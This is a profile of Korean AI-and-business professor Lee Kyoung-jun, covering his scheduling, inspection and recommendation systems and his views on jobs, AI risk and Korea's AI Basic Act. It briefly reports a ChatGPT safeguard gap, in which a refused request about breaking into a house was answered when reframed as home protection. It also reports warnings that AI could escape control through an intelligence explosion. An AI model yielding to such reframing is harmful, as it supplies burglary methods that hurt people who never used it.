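# Lee Kyoung-jun (이경전) on AI in business and society

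## Lee's career and the AI systems he helped build

Lee Kyoung-jun (이경전), who publishes in English as Kyoung Jun Lee, is a South Korean professor of AI and business at Kyung Hee University in Seoul. Since the early 1990s he has built AI systems with a shipyard, a construction company, a maker of car parts and a payment company. He also comments on AI for the Korean public.

Lee earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in management science at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), finishing the doctorate in 1995. He later earned a master's degree in public administration at Seoul National University and completed the doctoral coursework there in 2003. He held visiting posts at Carnegie Mellon in 1996–1997, at MIT in 2009 and at Berkeley in 2010, according to SIGGRAPH Asia's conference biography *Kyoung Jun Lee* (2022). He won the Innovative Applications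 of Artificial Intelligence award from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 1995, 1997 and 2020, and a Korean presidential award in 2018 for his work on e-government. Kyung Hee University's faculty page, *이경전 교수*, lists his fields as AI applications, AI platforms, AI-based start-ups and AI governance systems.

Lee also founded Benple, which works on AI and connected devices, and Allwinware, an e-commerce company built on patents. He has also directed the User Centric AI Institute at HAREX InfoTech, a Korean payment company. It is unclear whether he still holds that post in late 2026. An undated World Governments Summit profile, *Kyoung Jun Lee*, gives him the title, but the latest dated link to the institute is a March 2024 paper on which he lists it as his second affiliation. His tie to HAREX gives him a commercial interest in some of what he writes about, especially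 AI platforms that many shops share, because HAREX runs one.

### Schedules for ships and apartment blocks

Lee's systems of the 1990s belong to the era of expert systems, programs that apply rules that engineers collected from human specialists. His systems all used constraint-based planning, which finds a schedule or plan that stays within stated limits, such as deadlines, space and labour.

The earliest system, DAS (Daewoo Shipbuilding Scheduling), came out of a joint project between KAIST and Daewoo Shipbuilding, then one of the largest shipbuilders in the world. Daewoo had already tried several project-management programs without success. In *DAS*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (1995) wrote that these programs failed because they could not represent what experienced schedulers knew or plan floor space as the layout changed from day to day. Kyoung Jun Lee is the second of nine authors on that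 article, after Jae Kyu Lee, and the first author of the conference version, Lee, Hong and colleagues (1995).

Workers build a large ship from 400 to 500 steel blocks. They assemble flat-bottomed blocks in one shop and curved ones in another, sometimes join several into a larger block, and then lift them into the dock one at a time, because each dock has only one crane big enough. If the schedule is poor, crews wait for parts and then work expensive overtime to catch up.

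For each block, DAS takes in its neighbours on every side, the days and man-hours that each job on it needs, and the shop that will build it. It also holds ten kinds of technical constraint. In the middle of the hull, for example, the bottom must go in before the bulkheads, then the side shell, then the deck. The dock scheduler builds up its sequence as follows:

1. It picks a first block, the keel-laying block, from those that the rules allow.
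2. It lists every block adjacent to the ones already in place.
3. It strikes out those that would break a technical constraint.
4. It ranks the rest by how busy the assembly shops are and how early work could start at the dock, adds the best one to the sequence and returns to step 2.
5. If step 3 leaves nothing, it takes back the last block and tries another.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the procedure with three blocks already in the dock and ten neighbours that could follow. The technical constraints rule out eight and leave P1 and P2, both flat-bottomed, for an opening on day 7. In an invented example of the choice between them, the flat-block shop can supply 100 man-hours a day and has already committed 90 on days 3 and 4 and 60 on days 5 and 6. P1 needs four days at 20 man-hours a day, so it would have to start on day 3 and would raise the shop's load to 110 on days 3 and 4, over its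 limit. P2 needs two days at 30 man-hours a day, so it can start on day 5 and bring the load to 90. P2 therefore goes next, and P1 waits for a later opening.

The article also prints the full record of a real block, bottom section 5060-203. The block needed nine days and 346 man-hours in the shop, which DAS scheduled for 3–11 January 1992. Work at the dock took another 203 man-hours on 9–13 February. Setting the block down took one day and fitting took the next four, with welding alongside for the last three.

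After the dock scheduler sets a sequence, it assigns each assembly shop a due date for every block, and separate programs plan the work inside the shops. If a shop's program finds no plan that meets a date, it flags the conflict, and the yard moves the date or pays for overtime. Splitting the problem this way keeps each search small enough to finish.

Floor space was the harder problem, and Lee had been publishing on it with Jae Kyu Lee since 1992. The curved-block shop had about 15 work plates, areas with cranes where crews assemble the blocks. An earlier Daewoo program had treated every block as a rectangle, and the yard's schedulers rejected it because it wasted too much room. DAS uses polygons. It finds the region where a new block fits on a plate without overlapping the others, then tries only the corner points of that region. This shortcut can miss the best position, but it gave satisfactory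 layouts with a manageable amount of computing. When a block does not fit, the program tries another place before another date, because changing dates either delays a block or leaves unfinished work standing in the yard.

Daewoo began using DAS in January 1994. The three-year project cost about $834,000, and the company expected a benefit of about $4 million a year. It reached that figure by crediting DAS with 30 percent of a 15 percent yearly gain in production productivity, and with half of the improvement in planning productivity. Those shares are the company's estimates, and Lee and colleagues give no before-and-after figures for overtime, idle time or late deliveries. The change in working practice is better documented. Schedulers could try several strategies and keep the best result, and the yard planned dates and floor space together instead of fixing the dates first and then looking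 for space. The 1991 prototypes needed design information that Daewoo's drawing software could not supply, so the team cut the systems back to what the available data could support and improved them as more data arrived.

The second award-winning system, FASTrak-APT, planned the construction of apartment buildings for Hyundai Engineering and Construction. Planners there had to produce a project network, a chart showing all the activities in a project and which ones must come before others. They usually did this by altering the plan of an earlier project. In *Case and Constraint-Based Apartment Construction Project Planning System*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (1997) modelled the program on this practice.

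The steps appear in an earlier design paper by Kim, Lee and Lee (1996), *건설 프로젝트 공정표 생성을 위한 사례기반 전문가시스템의 설계* ("Design of a case-based expert system for generating construction project schedules"). Each stored case pairs the features of a past project with its finished network, including the buildings, construction methods, activities and resources. The program retrieves the most similar case, adds and deletes activities to suit the new project, and corrects the order of work to satisfy the precedence constraints. It then adjusts the plan to the user's requirements. For instance, if the new project has a basement and the old one had none, the program must insert the basement work and schedule the ground floor after it. Where a stored case is incomplete, general rules and the human planner supply what is missing.

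Lee, Kim and colleagues report that the system "drastically reduced" the time and effort of initial planning and improved the plans, but they give no figures for either gain. They describe an advantage in bidding for contracts only as something Hyundai expected. Kim and Lee (2004) later addressed a limit of the method in *Criteria of good project network generator and its fulfillment*, arguing that past cases alone do not yield a proper plan for a new project. Rules and constraints improve the plan, and developers can check the rules and the cases against each other. For complex projects, Kim and Lee used several past cases instead of the single closest one.

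### Inspecting weld nuts

Lee's biographies do not name the system that won the 2020 award. The year and the conference suggest that it was the inspection system described in *Embedding Convolution Neural Network-Based Defect Finder for Deployed Vision Inspector* (Lee, Kwon and colleagues, 2020), a paper presented at that year's Innovative Applications conference. Kyung Hee University and Lee's own company, Benple, built the system for Frontec, a Korean company that makes nuts and bolts for the car industry.

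Frontec already had a machine with cameras that checked the size and thread of each weld nut. Its customers then began to reject nuts with slight surface damage, even when they worked. Staff had to sort them by eye, and their judgments varied from person to person and with fatigue. Frontec wanted a program that would catch surface defects with at least 95 percent accuracy and within 0.2 seconds, roughly the time a nut takes to travel from the camera to the air gun that sorts it.

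The team trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in images from labelled examples. The team had 1,198 photographs of the upper side of nuts and 2,031 of the underside. Each set included 500 normal nuts, and the rest had defects such as bursts, dents and leftover metal chips. The system finds the circular nut, crops the image around it and shrinks it from 1920 × 1600 pixels to 224 × 224. The network then classifies the nut as normal or defective.

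Much of the difficulty was in fitting the network into the existing machine. Loading it took tens of seconds, and the machine's control software restarted it for every inspection. The team therefore ran the network as a separate server on the inspector's own computer, so it loaded once and stayed in memory.

Lee and colleagues report accuracy above 99 percent and a response time of about 0.14 seconds, which met both of Frontec's requirements. They measured accuracy on about 650 images, the fifth of the photographs they had held back for testing. They also used those images to choose the network's settings, which tends to inflate measured accuracy. More than half of the photographs showed defects, which are uncommon on the production line, so the figure may not reflect accuracy there.

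The expected financial gain is $20,000 a month, with $16,000 saved on labour, including overtime, and $4,000 on inspections at customers' sites. At that rate, the savings would equal the $90,000 public grant for the seven-month project in under five months.

### General Commerce Intelligence

In March 2024 Lee turned to the problems of small shops, which have too little data to train good AI of their own and do not want to give that data to a large platform. *General Commerce Intelligence*, a paper for the AAAI conference, describes a recommendation engine (GCI) for the UB Platform, which HAREX uses to handle payments for many merchants. Lee wrote the paper with Baek Jeong and Suhyeon Kim of Kyung Hee and Dam Kim and Dongju Park of the HAREX institute.

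In the paper, the team also defines user-centric AI, the idea in the institute's name. Under this definition, the AI provider should pursue user-centred goals in a way it can sustain, data and services should serve the user's convenience and benefit rather than the provider's, and the system should protect the privacy of people and business users as far as possible. On the UB Platform, this means HAREX supplies the models while customers and merchants keep ownership and control of their data.

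GCI starts from payment receipts. The team removes customer identities and keeps the names of the merchant and the product. These names can be compared across thousands of shops, whereas the product codes that ordinary recommendation systems often rely on differ from shop to shop. GCI splits the names into words and treats two purchases as related when they share some. In the paper's example, a seafood pizza and a cheese pizza from a shop called Pizzaya share two words, "Pizzaya" and "pizza", out of four different words. Their Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of different words, is 2/4, or 0.5. A seafood pasta from another shop shares only "seafood" with the seafood pizza, which gives 1/5, or 0.2.

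The engine is a small transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. It is trained on sequences of five purchases to predict the fifth from the first four. Because it generates product names word by word, it sometimes produces one that does not exist. For recommendations, GCI replaces such a name with the most similar real one. The team also treats the made-up names as ideas for new products, and the fried-chicken chain Genesis BBQ launched one of them, the "Rose Sauce Fried Chicken Set", in April 2022.

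Merchants can also use these predictions to advertise a product to the customers GCI recommends it to. A product that GCI recommends often is likely to be in demand, and merchants can bundle products that it recommends together.

To protect the merchants' data, the team used federated learning, which trains a shared model across several data holders without pooling their raw data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and uploads the resulting weights, the numbers the model has learned. A central server averages the weights and sends them back, and the cycle repeats. Lee and colleagues added a restriction they call glocalization, under which participants share only the model's inner layers. Each participant keeps the layers that translate between words and numbers to itself, partly because every participant has a different vocabulary and the layers would not match.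 By the paper's parameter counts, a participant with the short menu of a chicken chain shares about 70 percent of its model, compared with about 4 percent for one with the vocabulary of a food-delivery app.

The test data came from Genesis BBQ and Ulsan Pedal, a city-run food-delivery app with 2,655 merchants. The team split each dataset in two to create four participants, then compared three ways of training. The table gives the share of cases in which the customer's next purchase was among the model's ten suggestions.

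| Training method | BBQ 1 | BBQ 2 | Ulsan Pedal 1 | Ulsan Pedal 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each participant alone | 44.3% | 45.5% | 11.0% | 11.7% |
| Federated, inner layers only | 47.8% | 52.2% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| All data pooled | 42.5% | 40.4% | 9.7% | 9.9% |

Federated training did best for all four participants, and pooling the data did worst. Lee and colleagues conclude that federated learning can beat simple pooling when the data differ widely between participants. That would be welcome for a platform that promises not to pool data, but the evidence is thin. The models trained alone and on pooled data both showed signs of overfitting, meaning they had learned the training records too closely to predict new ones well, and a better-tuned pooled model might have closed the gap. The four participants were also halves of two datasets the researchers already held, which is an easier setting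 than a federation of rival businesses. The team did not measure how much an outsider could infer about a merchant's sales from the weights the merchant shares, so the privacy benefit is inferred from the design.

A separate test on Ulsan Pedal data supports the decision to split names into words. The right purchase was among the ten suggestions 7.3 percent of the time with splitting, 2.2 percent without it, and 0.04 percent with random guessing.

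GCI also went into service. Between July 2022 and June 2023, Ulsan Pedal recorded 29,933 purchases, of which 1,891 (6.32 percent) came through AI recommendations. Lee and colleagues compared this with a figure of about 5 percent for the accuracy of Amazon's recommendations. The two numbers measure different things, and customers would surely have made some of those 1,891 purchases anyway. Only a comparison with similar customers who saw no recommendations could show how many extra sales GCI produced. The project's timeline lists such a test for the third year, but the paper includes no result from it.

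The team has also applied user-centric AI to personal data. Its design, called Digital Me, measures a person's health, finances or state of mind, predicts changes and recommends what to do. In a test on healthcare data, a federated model adapted to each participant performed 31 percent better than models trained separately.

By the project's third year the researchers had moved on to generative AI such as ChatGPT, which produces text, images, code or other content on request. They used it to develop shopping by conversation and persuasive messages written for individual customers. Lee also co-wrote a 2024 article on personalised marketing with generative AI. Kyung Hee University's research portal listed 30 citations for that article and four for the GCI paper.

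## His case for AI in business, and its effects on jobs and education

In July 2026 Lee published an article in the Electronic Times (전자신문), a Korean technology newspaper, that drew a general lesson from the systems he had helped build. Its title was *인공지능을 비용 절감보다는 수익 창출의 도구로* ("AI as a tool for earning revenue rather than cutting costs").

### Revenue before savings

Lee writes that when managers bring in AI to cut costs, anxiety, resistance and stagnation inevitably grow inside the organisation, but when they use it to relieve operational difficulties and open up new demand, it energises the organisation. A plausible reason is that employees control much of what an AI project needs. The shipyard and construction systems relied on rules and past plans from specialists, and people who expect a program to replace them have little reason to explain their work to its builders.

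Lee writes that the successful systems he worked on over 35 years all brought in and sustained sales by removing friction on a path that led directly to revenue. Friction here means any slow or unreliable step between a company and a sale. Lee illustrates the column with Hyundai's apartment-planning system, FASTrak-APT. If planners can draft a construction schedule faster, the company can prepare more or better bids and may win more work.

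The published results of his systems give this claim only weak support. Hyundai's advantage in bidding was only expected. Daewoo's estimate for the shipbuilding system, DAS, was based on productivity. Higher productivity can raise revenue if a yard has orders waiting for dock space, but the estimate did not count extra ships. At Frontec, the maker of weld nuts, the entire expected gain was from savings, 80 percent of them in labour. Only the recommendation engine, GCI, has sales figures, and they do not isolate the extra sales.

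The Frontec case also shows that the two aims are hard to separate. Its customers were rejecting damaged nuts, so better inspection probably protected sales too. A manager could truthfully describe the same system to the board as a saving and to the staff as a way to keep customers. Lee's advice is therefore partly about how managers explain AI to employees. But employees will also watch what happens to their jobs, and a system introduced as a source of growth can still leave less work for the people who sorted nuts by eye.

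Another weakness is that Lee draws his evidence from successful systems, which he finds removed friction on the way to revenue. To know whether this caused their success, he would also need to examine projects that aimed at revenue and failed, and projects that aimed at savings and succeeded. His own successes, which include two award winners, are an unusually favourable sample. His papers do mention failures, but these were Daewoo's earlier planning programs, which failed because they fitted the work badly, and that can happen whatever the company hopes to gain.

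### Klarna's return to hiring

Klarna, a Swedish financial technology company, is a test case from outside Lee's own work. Kim Tae-hyung (김태형, 2026), a professor at Dankook University, recounts it in *AI 네이티브(Native), 우리는 어떤 시대에 살고 있는가(중)* ("AI-native: what kind of age are we living in?"). In 2024 Klarna's AI agent began doing the work of 700 customer-service staff, and the time to resolve a problem fell from 11 minutes to 2. The company cut its workforce from 5,500 to 3,400 and boasted of the savings, but later began hiring again. According to Kim, customers cared less about a fast reply than about knowing a person was on the line.

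The reversal loosely fits Lee's warning about cost-cutting. Klarna's workforce fell by 2,100, three times the number of people whose work the agent took over, so automated customer service does not by itself explain the reduction. Lee's argument also depends on how employees react, while Kim's account focuses on what customers wanted. A company can rehire some people and still keep most of its savings, and Kim does not say how many Klarna rehired.

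Kim draws a different lesson from the case. In Kim's view, Klarna added AI to its existing customer-service organisation without changing its decision-making procedures. Kim calls this embedded AI. An AI-native organisation, by contrast, assumes from the start that AI is at the centre of decisions and reassigns authority, procedures and responsibility for results accordingly. If Kim is right, a company that uses embedded AI to pursue revenue will run into the same trouble as one that uses it to pursue savings.

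Lee's systems do not settle which of them is right. The weld-nut inspector succeeded when added to an existing machine, whereas DAS came with a change in how the shipyard planned. A narrow task such as spotting a damaged nut may need little reorganisation, but in customer service someone must have the authority to decide on refunds, exceptions and complaints.

### Which companies gain from generative AI

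Lee was urging companies to pursue new markets within months of OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. At a round table at the Korean newspaper Asia Economy in February 2023, he compared the moment to the early days of search engines, when companies were still competing for the position that Google would take. He wanted Korean companies to enter the race at once. The reporter Yuri Choi recorded the exchange in *Professor Lee Kyung-jeon, Kyung Hee University, Department of Business Administration*. The English version is a machine-assisted translation, so its wording may differ from Lee's own.

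About six years earlier, Lee had written in a column that he would not invest in AI speakers, which are voice-controlled home devices, because they could not hold a real conversation. He accepted that ChatGPT gave wrong answers to questions with a definite answer, but he thought people would use it anyway because, unlike the speakers, it could keep a conversation going and acknowledge a mistake when a user pointed it out. An acquaintance had told him it would be worth $20 a month, and Lee expected more people to use it once companies connected other services to it.

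He credited much of the improvement to human feedback, in which people score a model's answers and training steers the model towards those that score well. In his example, GPT-3, which had no such training, answered that a foot has two eyes, while GPT-3.5 correctly answered that it has none. He also described a gap in ChatGPT's safeguards. It would at first refuse to explain how to break into someone else's house, but it would describe the method to a user who asked how to protect their own.

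Lee told the editors that management would decide the competition, because researchers had published the technology and it was the same for everyone. The transformer came from a 2017 Google paper, and the Korean search company Naver had built its HyperClova model by following published papers. Google had the technology but held back, he said, because a chatbot could take business away from its search engine. Large companies also had to consider regulation and legal risks. Lee suggested that search companies such as Naver might need to spin off a new company that would compete with headquarters.

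His warning example was Cyworld, a Korean social network that belonged to the SK group. SK's rival KT had adopted the iPhone, and Cyworld was slow to release an iPhone app. It fell behind on smartphones and eventually disappeared. In Lee's view, it had protected its immediate profits and domestic market, and so lost the chance to become a global service like Facebook. His lesson, as in his 2026 column, is to put future demand ahead of present savings, but he drew it after the outcome was known. Companies that move early into a new market often fail too, and Cyworld's history cannot show how often moving early succeeds.

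The claim that everyone has the same technology is also hard to reconcile with Lee's other work. Published methods do not give every company the same data, and GCI, which he presented a year later, was a response to small shops having too little of it. At the round table, the editors reported that developers of conversational AI struggled to find enough well-written text. Lee replied that OpenAI may have trained on data without permission, and compared the coming copyright disputes to those over Soribada, a Korean music-sharing service, twenty years earlier. He also conceded that Korean AI could fall behind because Korean has far fewer speakers than English, though he expected translation to improve.

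A 2026 survey gives his emphasis on management some support. According to Kim, the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry surveyed 3,000 employees and published the results in June. Generative AI was used by 66.5 percent of employees at large companies and 52.7 percent at small and medium-sized ones, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. When employees had company support and the skills to use AI, the gap narrowed to 4 points. This suggests that small companies can catch up in AI use without growing. The survey is weaker evidence about profit, and companies that support their staff in using AI may also differ in other ways, such as the kind of work they do.

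### Jobs

At the 2023 round table, Lee rejected the idea that AI eliminates jobs. He argued that automation lowers labour costs, which can make the market grow. For example, if a person produces an article for 1 million won, AI might produce one for 100,000 won, and the same would apply to pictures. He imagined a new kind of newspaper that would install cameras in Chungmuro, a district of central Seoul, and collect stories from the street. Other industries and services that nobody had yet thought of would follow.

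Lee did not expect every occupation to survive. He thought people who draw simple backgrounds would no longer be needed, and he saw no future for the media industry if article prices fell and the market could not expand. His denial that AI eliminates jobs makes sense only as a claim about the total number of jobs, with new jobs making up for those lost.

Whether it does depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. Suppose a publisher sells 1,000 articles a month at 1 million won each, earning 1 billion won. If the price drops to 100,000 won, in line with Lee's figures for cost, the publisher must sell 10,000 articles to earn the same amount. If it sells 5,000, income falls to 500 million won, leaving less money for wages. Tenfold growth is a lot to expect from news, because readers have limited time. Work in new industries could make up for the loss, but Lee gave no estimate of how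 much there would be or how soon it would come.

In 2023 Lee presented lower labour costs as a route to a larger market, but in a 2026 column he warned companies against making savings the purpose of AI. The two positions are compatible if a company uses cheaper production to sell more. The later position puts more responsibility on managers, since a company that keeps the savings may never create the new demand. Lee made no confirmed forecast of total employment after 2023, so it is unclear whether he would still deny in late 2026 that AI eliminates jobs.

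Korean labour researchers have since described a problem that his argument does not address. Ji-yeon Jang of the Korea Labor Institute, writing after President Lee Jae-myung's government took office in June 2025, sees a severe employment crisis among young people. Companies that anticipate advances in AI are reducing new hiring. Existing employees can keep their jobs while fewer positions open for beginners, so layoff counts would not show the loss. Hiring can fall before AI is able to do the work, if employers expect that it soon will be. Employers also hire less when business is slow, so AI's share of the decline is difficult to measure.

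Jang is more hopeful about the longer term, because higher productivity may ease the labour shortages of an ageing society. Bang Hyung-jun (房亨埈, 2026), also of the Korea Labor Institute, makes the point more strongly in *AIと韓国労働市場の変化* ("AI and changes in the Korean labour market"), a presentation to a Korean–Japanese workshop in July 2026. Bang argues that Korea depends so heavily on foreign trade that it must adopt AI to stay competitive, and that replacing labour is by no means a bad thing when the working-age population is shrinking so fast. The presentation includes OECD projections in which Korea's working-age population shrinks more than any other member country's from 2023 to 2060.

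Lee defends AI on the grounds that new industries will create enough work to replace what it takes over. Bang instead argues that AI can take over work without causing mass unemployment because there will be fewer people to do it. Neither change helps someone looking for a first job in 2026, since the population will shrink over decades and the new industries may take years to appear. Jang therefore calls for vocational training and for policies that let young people take risks despite an uncertain future.

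### Examinations and education

Lee's confirmed statements do not cover examinations or what schools and universities should teach. A column in the Electronic Times on 29 November 2026, *AI 로켓을 움직이는 다섯 가지 힘* ("Five forces that drive the AI rocket"), covers both. Its authorship is unconfirmed, so it is not evidence of his views, but it is a useful guide to the Korean debate.

The column opens with the top scorer in a professional examination that year, who confessed to cheating with AI. The candidate filmed the questions with a tiny camera and sent them to an AI to check the answers, all from the front row of a room with two invigilators. For the columnist, the case shows that skill with AI is worth little without good judgment about where to use it, and that the rules for examinations have fallen behind the technology. The column sums this up in a formula:

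Performance = direction × a person's own ability × skill in using AI × the AI's performance × a system for adjusting direction

Performance here includes social value as well as economic results. If the direction is wrong, ability and technology amplify the harm. Because the factors multiply, better AI makes a person's own ability more valuable, so the columnist concludes that universities should teach the principles of each subject more thoroughly. Accounting students still need to learn accounting because someone has to check the AI's analysis for errors and take final responsibility for it. A lawyer who does not understand the law cannot simply file an AI-drafted complaint.

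The formula has no units or supporting data, and multiplying AI by human expertise assumes the disputed point that they strengthen each other. If AI becomes better than accountants at finding errors, their knowledge may add less to the result. The case for teaching accounting would then depend more on responsibility, and on whether people can answer for work they cannot check.

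## His views on AGI, AI risk and regulation

In his confirmed statements, Lee does not discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) or existential risk by name, nor does he cover superintelligence or AI consciousness, so calling him a sceptic or an alarmist would be a guess. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though definitions vary, and companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe it in stages based on how much a system can do and how independently it works. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future.

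### Robots that make robots

Lee came closest to these subjects at the Asia Economy round table on 9 February 2023. The editors asked whether AI would eventually lead to robots that recognise voices and movement. Lee said yes, and added that robots that make other robots could even emerge, as in science fiction. But he said companies have to concentrate on what they can sell now, so new technologies contribute to human welfare. According to Yuri Choi, he expected development to continue in that direction if society kept its market economy, democracy and rule of law.

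He did not elaborate, but one can fill in the reasoning. A company that sells AI needs customers, and few people will knowingly pay for a machine that harms them. If it does harm someone, a court can make the company pay damages. If the courts don't do enough, voters can elect a government that changes the law. The danger from a powerful machine then depends largely on the institutions around it.

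Lee gave no date for such robots and named no ability that AI would never acquire, so AI's progress by December 2026 does not prove him right or wrong. He was similarly noncommittal when the editors asked whether wrong answers were a fundamental limit of generative AI, saying only that the systems were "still imperfect".

One weakness of the argument is that customers mostly guard against harm to themselves. In Lee's example, ChatGPT described how to break into a house when the user claimed to be protecting it. A burglar who got that answer would have no reason to stop using ChatGPT, and the harm would fall on someone who never used it. Markets do little to prevent that kind of harm unless the law holds the seller liable.

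Two parts of Lee's answer are also in tension. He expected companies' need to sell products now to keep AI useful, but he also warned them against protecting immediate profits, citing Cyworld, the social network that missed the move to smartphones. A company that heeds this warning may spend years building something before any customer can judge it.

Choi Ki-young (최기영), an emeritus professor at Seoul National University and science minister from 2019 to 2021, is less confident about the institutions. Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reported his October 2026 keynote speech in *최기영이 꺼낸 '콘택트'…AI 시대, 인류는 준비됐나* ("Choi Ki-young brings up 'Contact': is humanity ready for the age of AI?"). Choi Ki-young said Korea should prepare now for AI that surpasses people and escapes their control. He cited Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who wrote that humanity is about to gain unimaginable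 power and that it is unclear whether its social, political and technological systems are mature enough for it.

Lee's argument holds only if democracy and the rule of law survive, but Choi Ki-young worries that they could survive and still be unable to cope.

Speed is one reason they might not cope. In September 2026, 22 AI researchers published a joint paper through a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy, asking what would happen if automating AI research set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI and each improvement makes the next come sooner. This is the software counterpart of Lee's robots that make robots. Kim Beom-su (김범수, 2026), in *“AI 지능 폭발 통제 못하면 인류 멸망” vs “AI는 폭주 안한다”* ("'Human extinction if we cannot control an AI intelligence explosion' vs 'AI does not run wild'"), reported the researchers' warning that, in the extreme case, an intelligence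 explosion could push humanity aside or end in extinction.

Suppose one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each generation after that takes half as long as the last. The next three would take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 10.5 months in all. Korea took a year to bring its AI law into force after enacting it. Customers and courts would be slower still, since they usually react after a product is on sale. Whether development would accelerate like this is disputed, because research also needs chips and experiments, which AI may not speed up as much as it does programming.

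Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the idea that AI will become uncontrollable. He has a commercial interest in this, since AI companies are Nvidia's main customers. Lee has made no confirmed reply to the researchers or to Choi Ki-young.

Choi Ki-young raised a further problem, which could arise even if people keep control of AI. Wealthy people will own and use more AI, he argued, so incomes will grow further apart unless the state redistributes the excess profits. He called for public agreement on measures such as a robot tax, a basic income and investment through a sovereign wealth fund. He wanted the discussion to start early, because people who already profit from an arrangement will resist changing it. Lee's claim that markets steer AI towards human welfare does not settle how the gains will be shared, because a company can sell a useful product while its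 owners keep most of the gains.

### The AI Basic Act

Lee's confirmed statements do not cover the AI Basic Act, South Korea's general law on AI, which combines support for industry with duties on some AI providers. Korea enacted it in January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. The law firm Shin & Kim (2026), in *AI 기본법 시행과 그 시사점* ("The AI Basic Act takes effect, and what it implies"), explains that the duties fall on companies that develop AI and on companies that use it in their own products or services. They apply to three overlapping categories:

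| Category | Meaning | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | AI that can seriously affect people's lives, safety or rights, as in healthcare | Human oversight and a risk-management plan, with provisions on impact assessment |
| Generative AI | Systems such as ChatGPT | Clear labelling |
| High-performance AI | AI trained with more computing power than a set threshold | Safety measures |

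The International Bar Association's *South Korea hopes to become AI leader* describes the oversight and labelling rules as mandatory. The government can order a company to correct a violation and fine it. The Act as passed caps fines at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A large company could easily afford this, so an order to change a product is probably the greater threat.

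The labelling rule could affect Lee's own field. His team has used generative AI to develop conversational shopping, and a company offering such a service in Korea would probably have to tell customers they were dealing with AI.

Yang Seung-yeop (양승엽, 2025) finds in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* ("The content of Korea's AI Basic Act and its limits within the social security system") that Korea's AI Basic Act falls between a European model that stresses basic rights and an American one that promotes industry, but leans towards industry. The government presents the two aims as compatible, saying that the Act will lay a "foundation for trust" and help Korea lead in AI while protecting citizens (reported in Mok, 2026, *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*).

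Critics doubt that the duties will produce much trust. Sejin Kim and Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, praise the Act's support for data infrastructure, industrial clusters and training. But in *통합적 접근의 명암* ("The light and shade of an integrated approach", 2025), they argue that computing thresholds, labels and high-impact designations add paperwork without making companies more accountable. A company could complete every form and still release a harmful product. Kim and Omaar want the National Assembly to amend the law.

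A more immediate difficulty is deciding what counts as "high-impact". At a hearing in February 2025, Choi Kyung-jin, a law professor at Gachon University, said the problem was that this term and "significant impact" were uncertain. A company that cannot tell whether its product qualifies must either pay for assessments it may not need or risk breaking the law. The Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* also reported calls for a grace period of two to three years, which would protect companies from fines but not clarify which products the law covers.

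Choi Ki-young draws the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He told his audience that promotion and regulation are not opposites, and that unclear or missing rules, which leave companies guessing, are a bigger problem than regulation itself. This is a good reply to the claim that any AI law holds industry back, but a weaker defense of the Act, because companies have to guess what its central term means.

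Lee's remarks from 2023 do not show which side he would take on regulation. He mentioned regulation and legal risk only to explain why large technology companies were cautious, and he did not ask for weaker rules. He also relies on the rule of law, which gives legislation some part in keeping AI useful.

Lee told the editors that OpenAI operated on a "no copyright" basis because its model writes new sentences instead of repeating the originals. He called this a characteristic of language models, not a way to avoid copyright. His argument addresses what a model produces, but not authors' objection to companies copying their work to train it. He did not say how the law should resolve that objection.

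### State support for Korean models

Lee has no confirmed position on sovereign AI (AI that a country builds and controls itself) or on state spending on Korean models and chips. However, his 2023 claim that published research gives every company the same technology is relevant to these issues.

Choi Ki-young's figures count against it. He said that large American companies use 100,000 to 200,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI, to develop a model, while Korean developers use 1,000 to 2,000. The difference is a hundredfold, even though the companies can read the same papers. Korea plans to acquire 260,000 GPUs by 2030, enough for only one or two models on the American scale, and Choi Ki-young warned that the GPUs will be of little use for large models if they are scattered across many sites. He proposed data centres that can link them. He added that the state could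 claim a share of the excess profits if taxpayers fund the infrastructure.

Ahn Cheol-soo, a lawmaker in the People Power Party, would put less weight on competing in general-purpose models. In The Asia Business Daily's *Interview with Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party*, from August 2026, he argued that Korea should develop AI for particular applications that suit its strengths instead of concentrating only on sovereign AI. Lee has spent his career on such applications, and the weld-nut inspector needed only a few thousand photographs. But an application built on a foreign model depends on the model owner's prices and terms, which is a large part of the case for sovereign AI. Ahn also wants an annual review of the AI Basic Act. Yearly changes could fix the act's vague terms, but companies would have to plan around rules that might soon change again.

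### AI in government

Lee has made few statements on policy, but he has experience of government. According to the International Institute of Communications' *Kyoung Jun Lee (Dr)*, he was a member of the Government 3.0 Committee and chaired its committee on information sharing and collaboration. Government 3.0 was a Korean programme of the 2010s to open public data and get agencies to share information. Such sharing matters for AI in public services because a system that helps people claim benefits, for example, may need records from several agencies. Sharing records also makes privacy harder to protect, a problem that Lee's later work on federated learning addresses for shops.

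On 15 February 2023, six days after the round table, Lee appeared on a 45-minute panel at the World Government Summit called "AI: Enabling Next-gen Government Services". The summit's profile lists six other participants, including Carlos Santiso of the OECD, Nele Leosk, an ambassador for digital affairs, and officials from Serbia and the emirate of Ajman. Lee's place on the panel indicates his standing in the field, but no confirmed account of his remarks is available.

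Kyung Hee University's faculty page lists "AI governance systems" as one of his research fields, but what he has done in this field is also unclear. The phrase could mean systems for controlling AI or AI systems that help to run governments and companies. None of the six representative papers on the page is about governance in either sense. Four describe the shipbuilding, construction and recommendation systems, and the other two cover negotiation between software agents in online trade and Expo visitors' use of near-field communication, the technology behind contactless payment.

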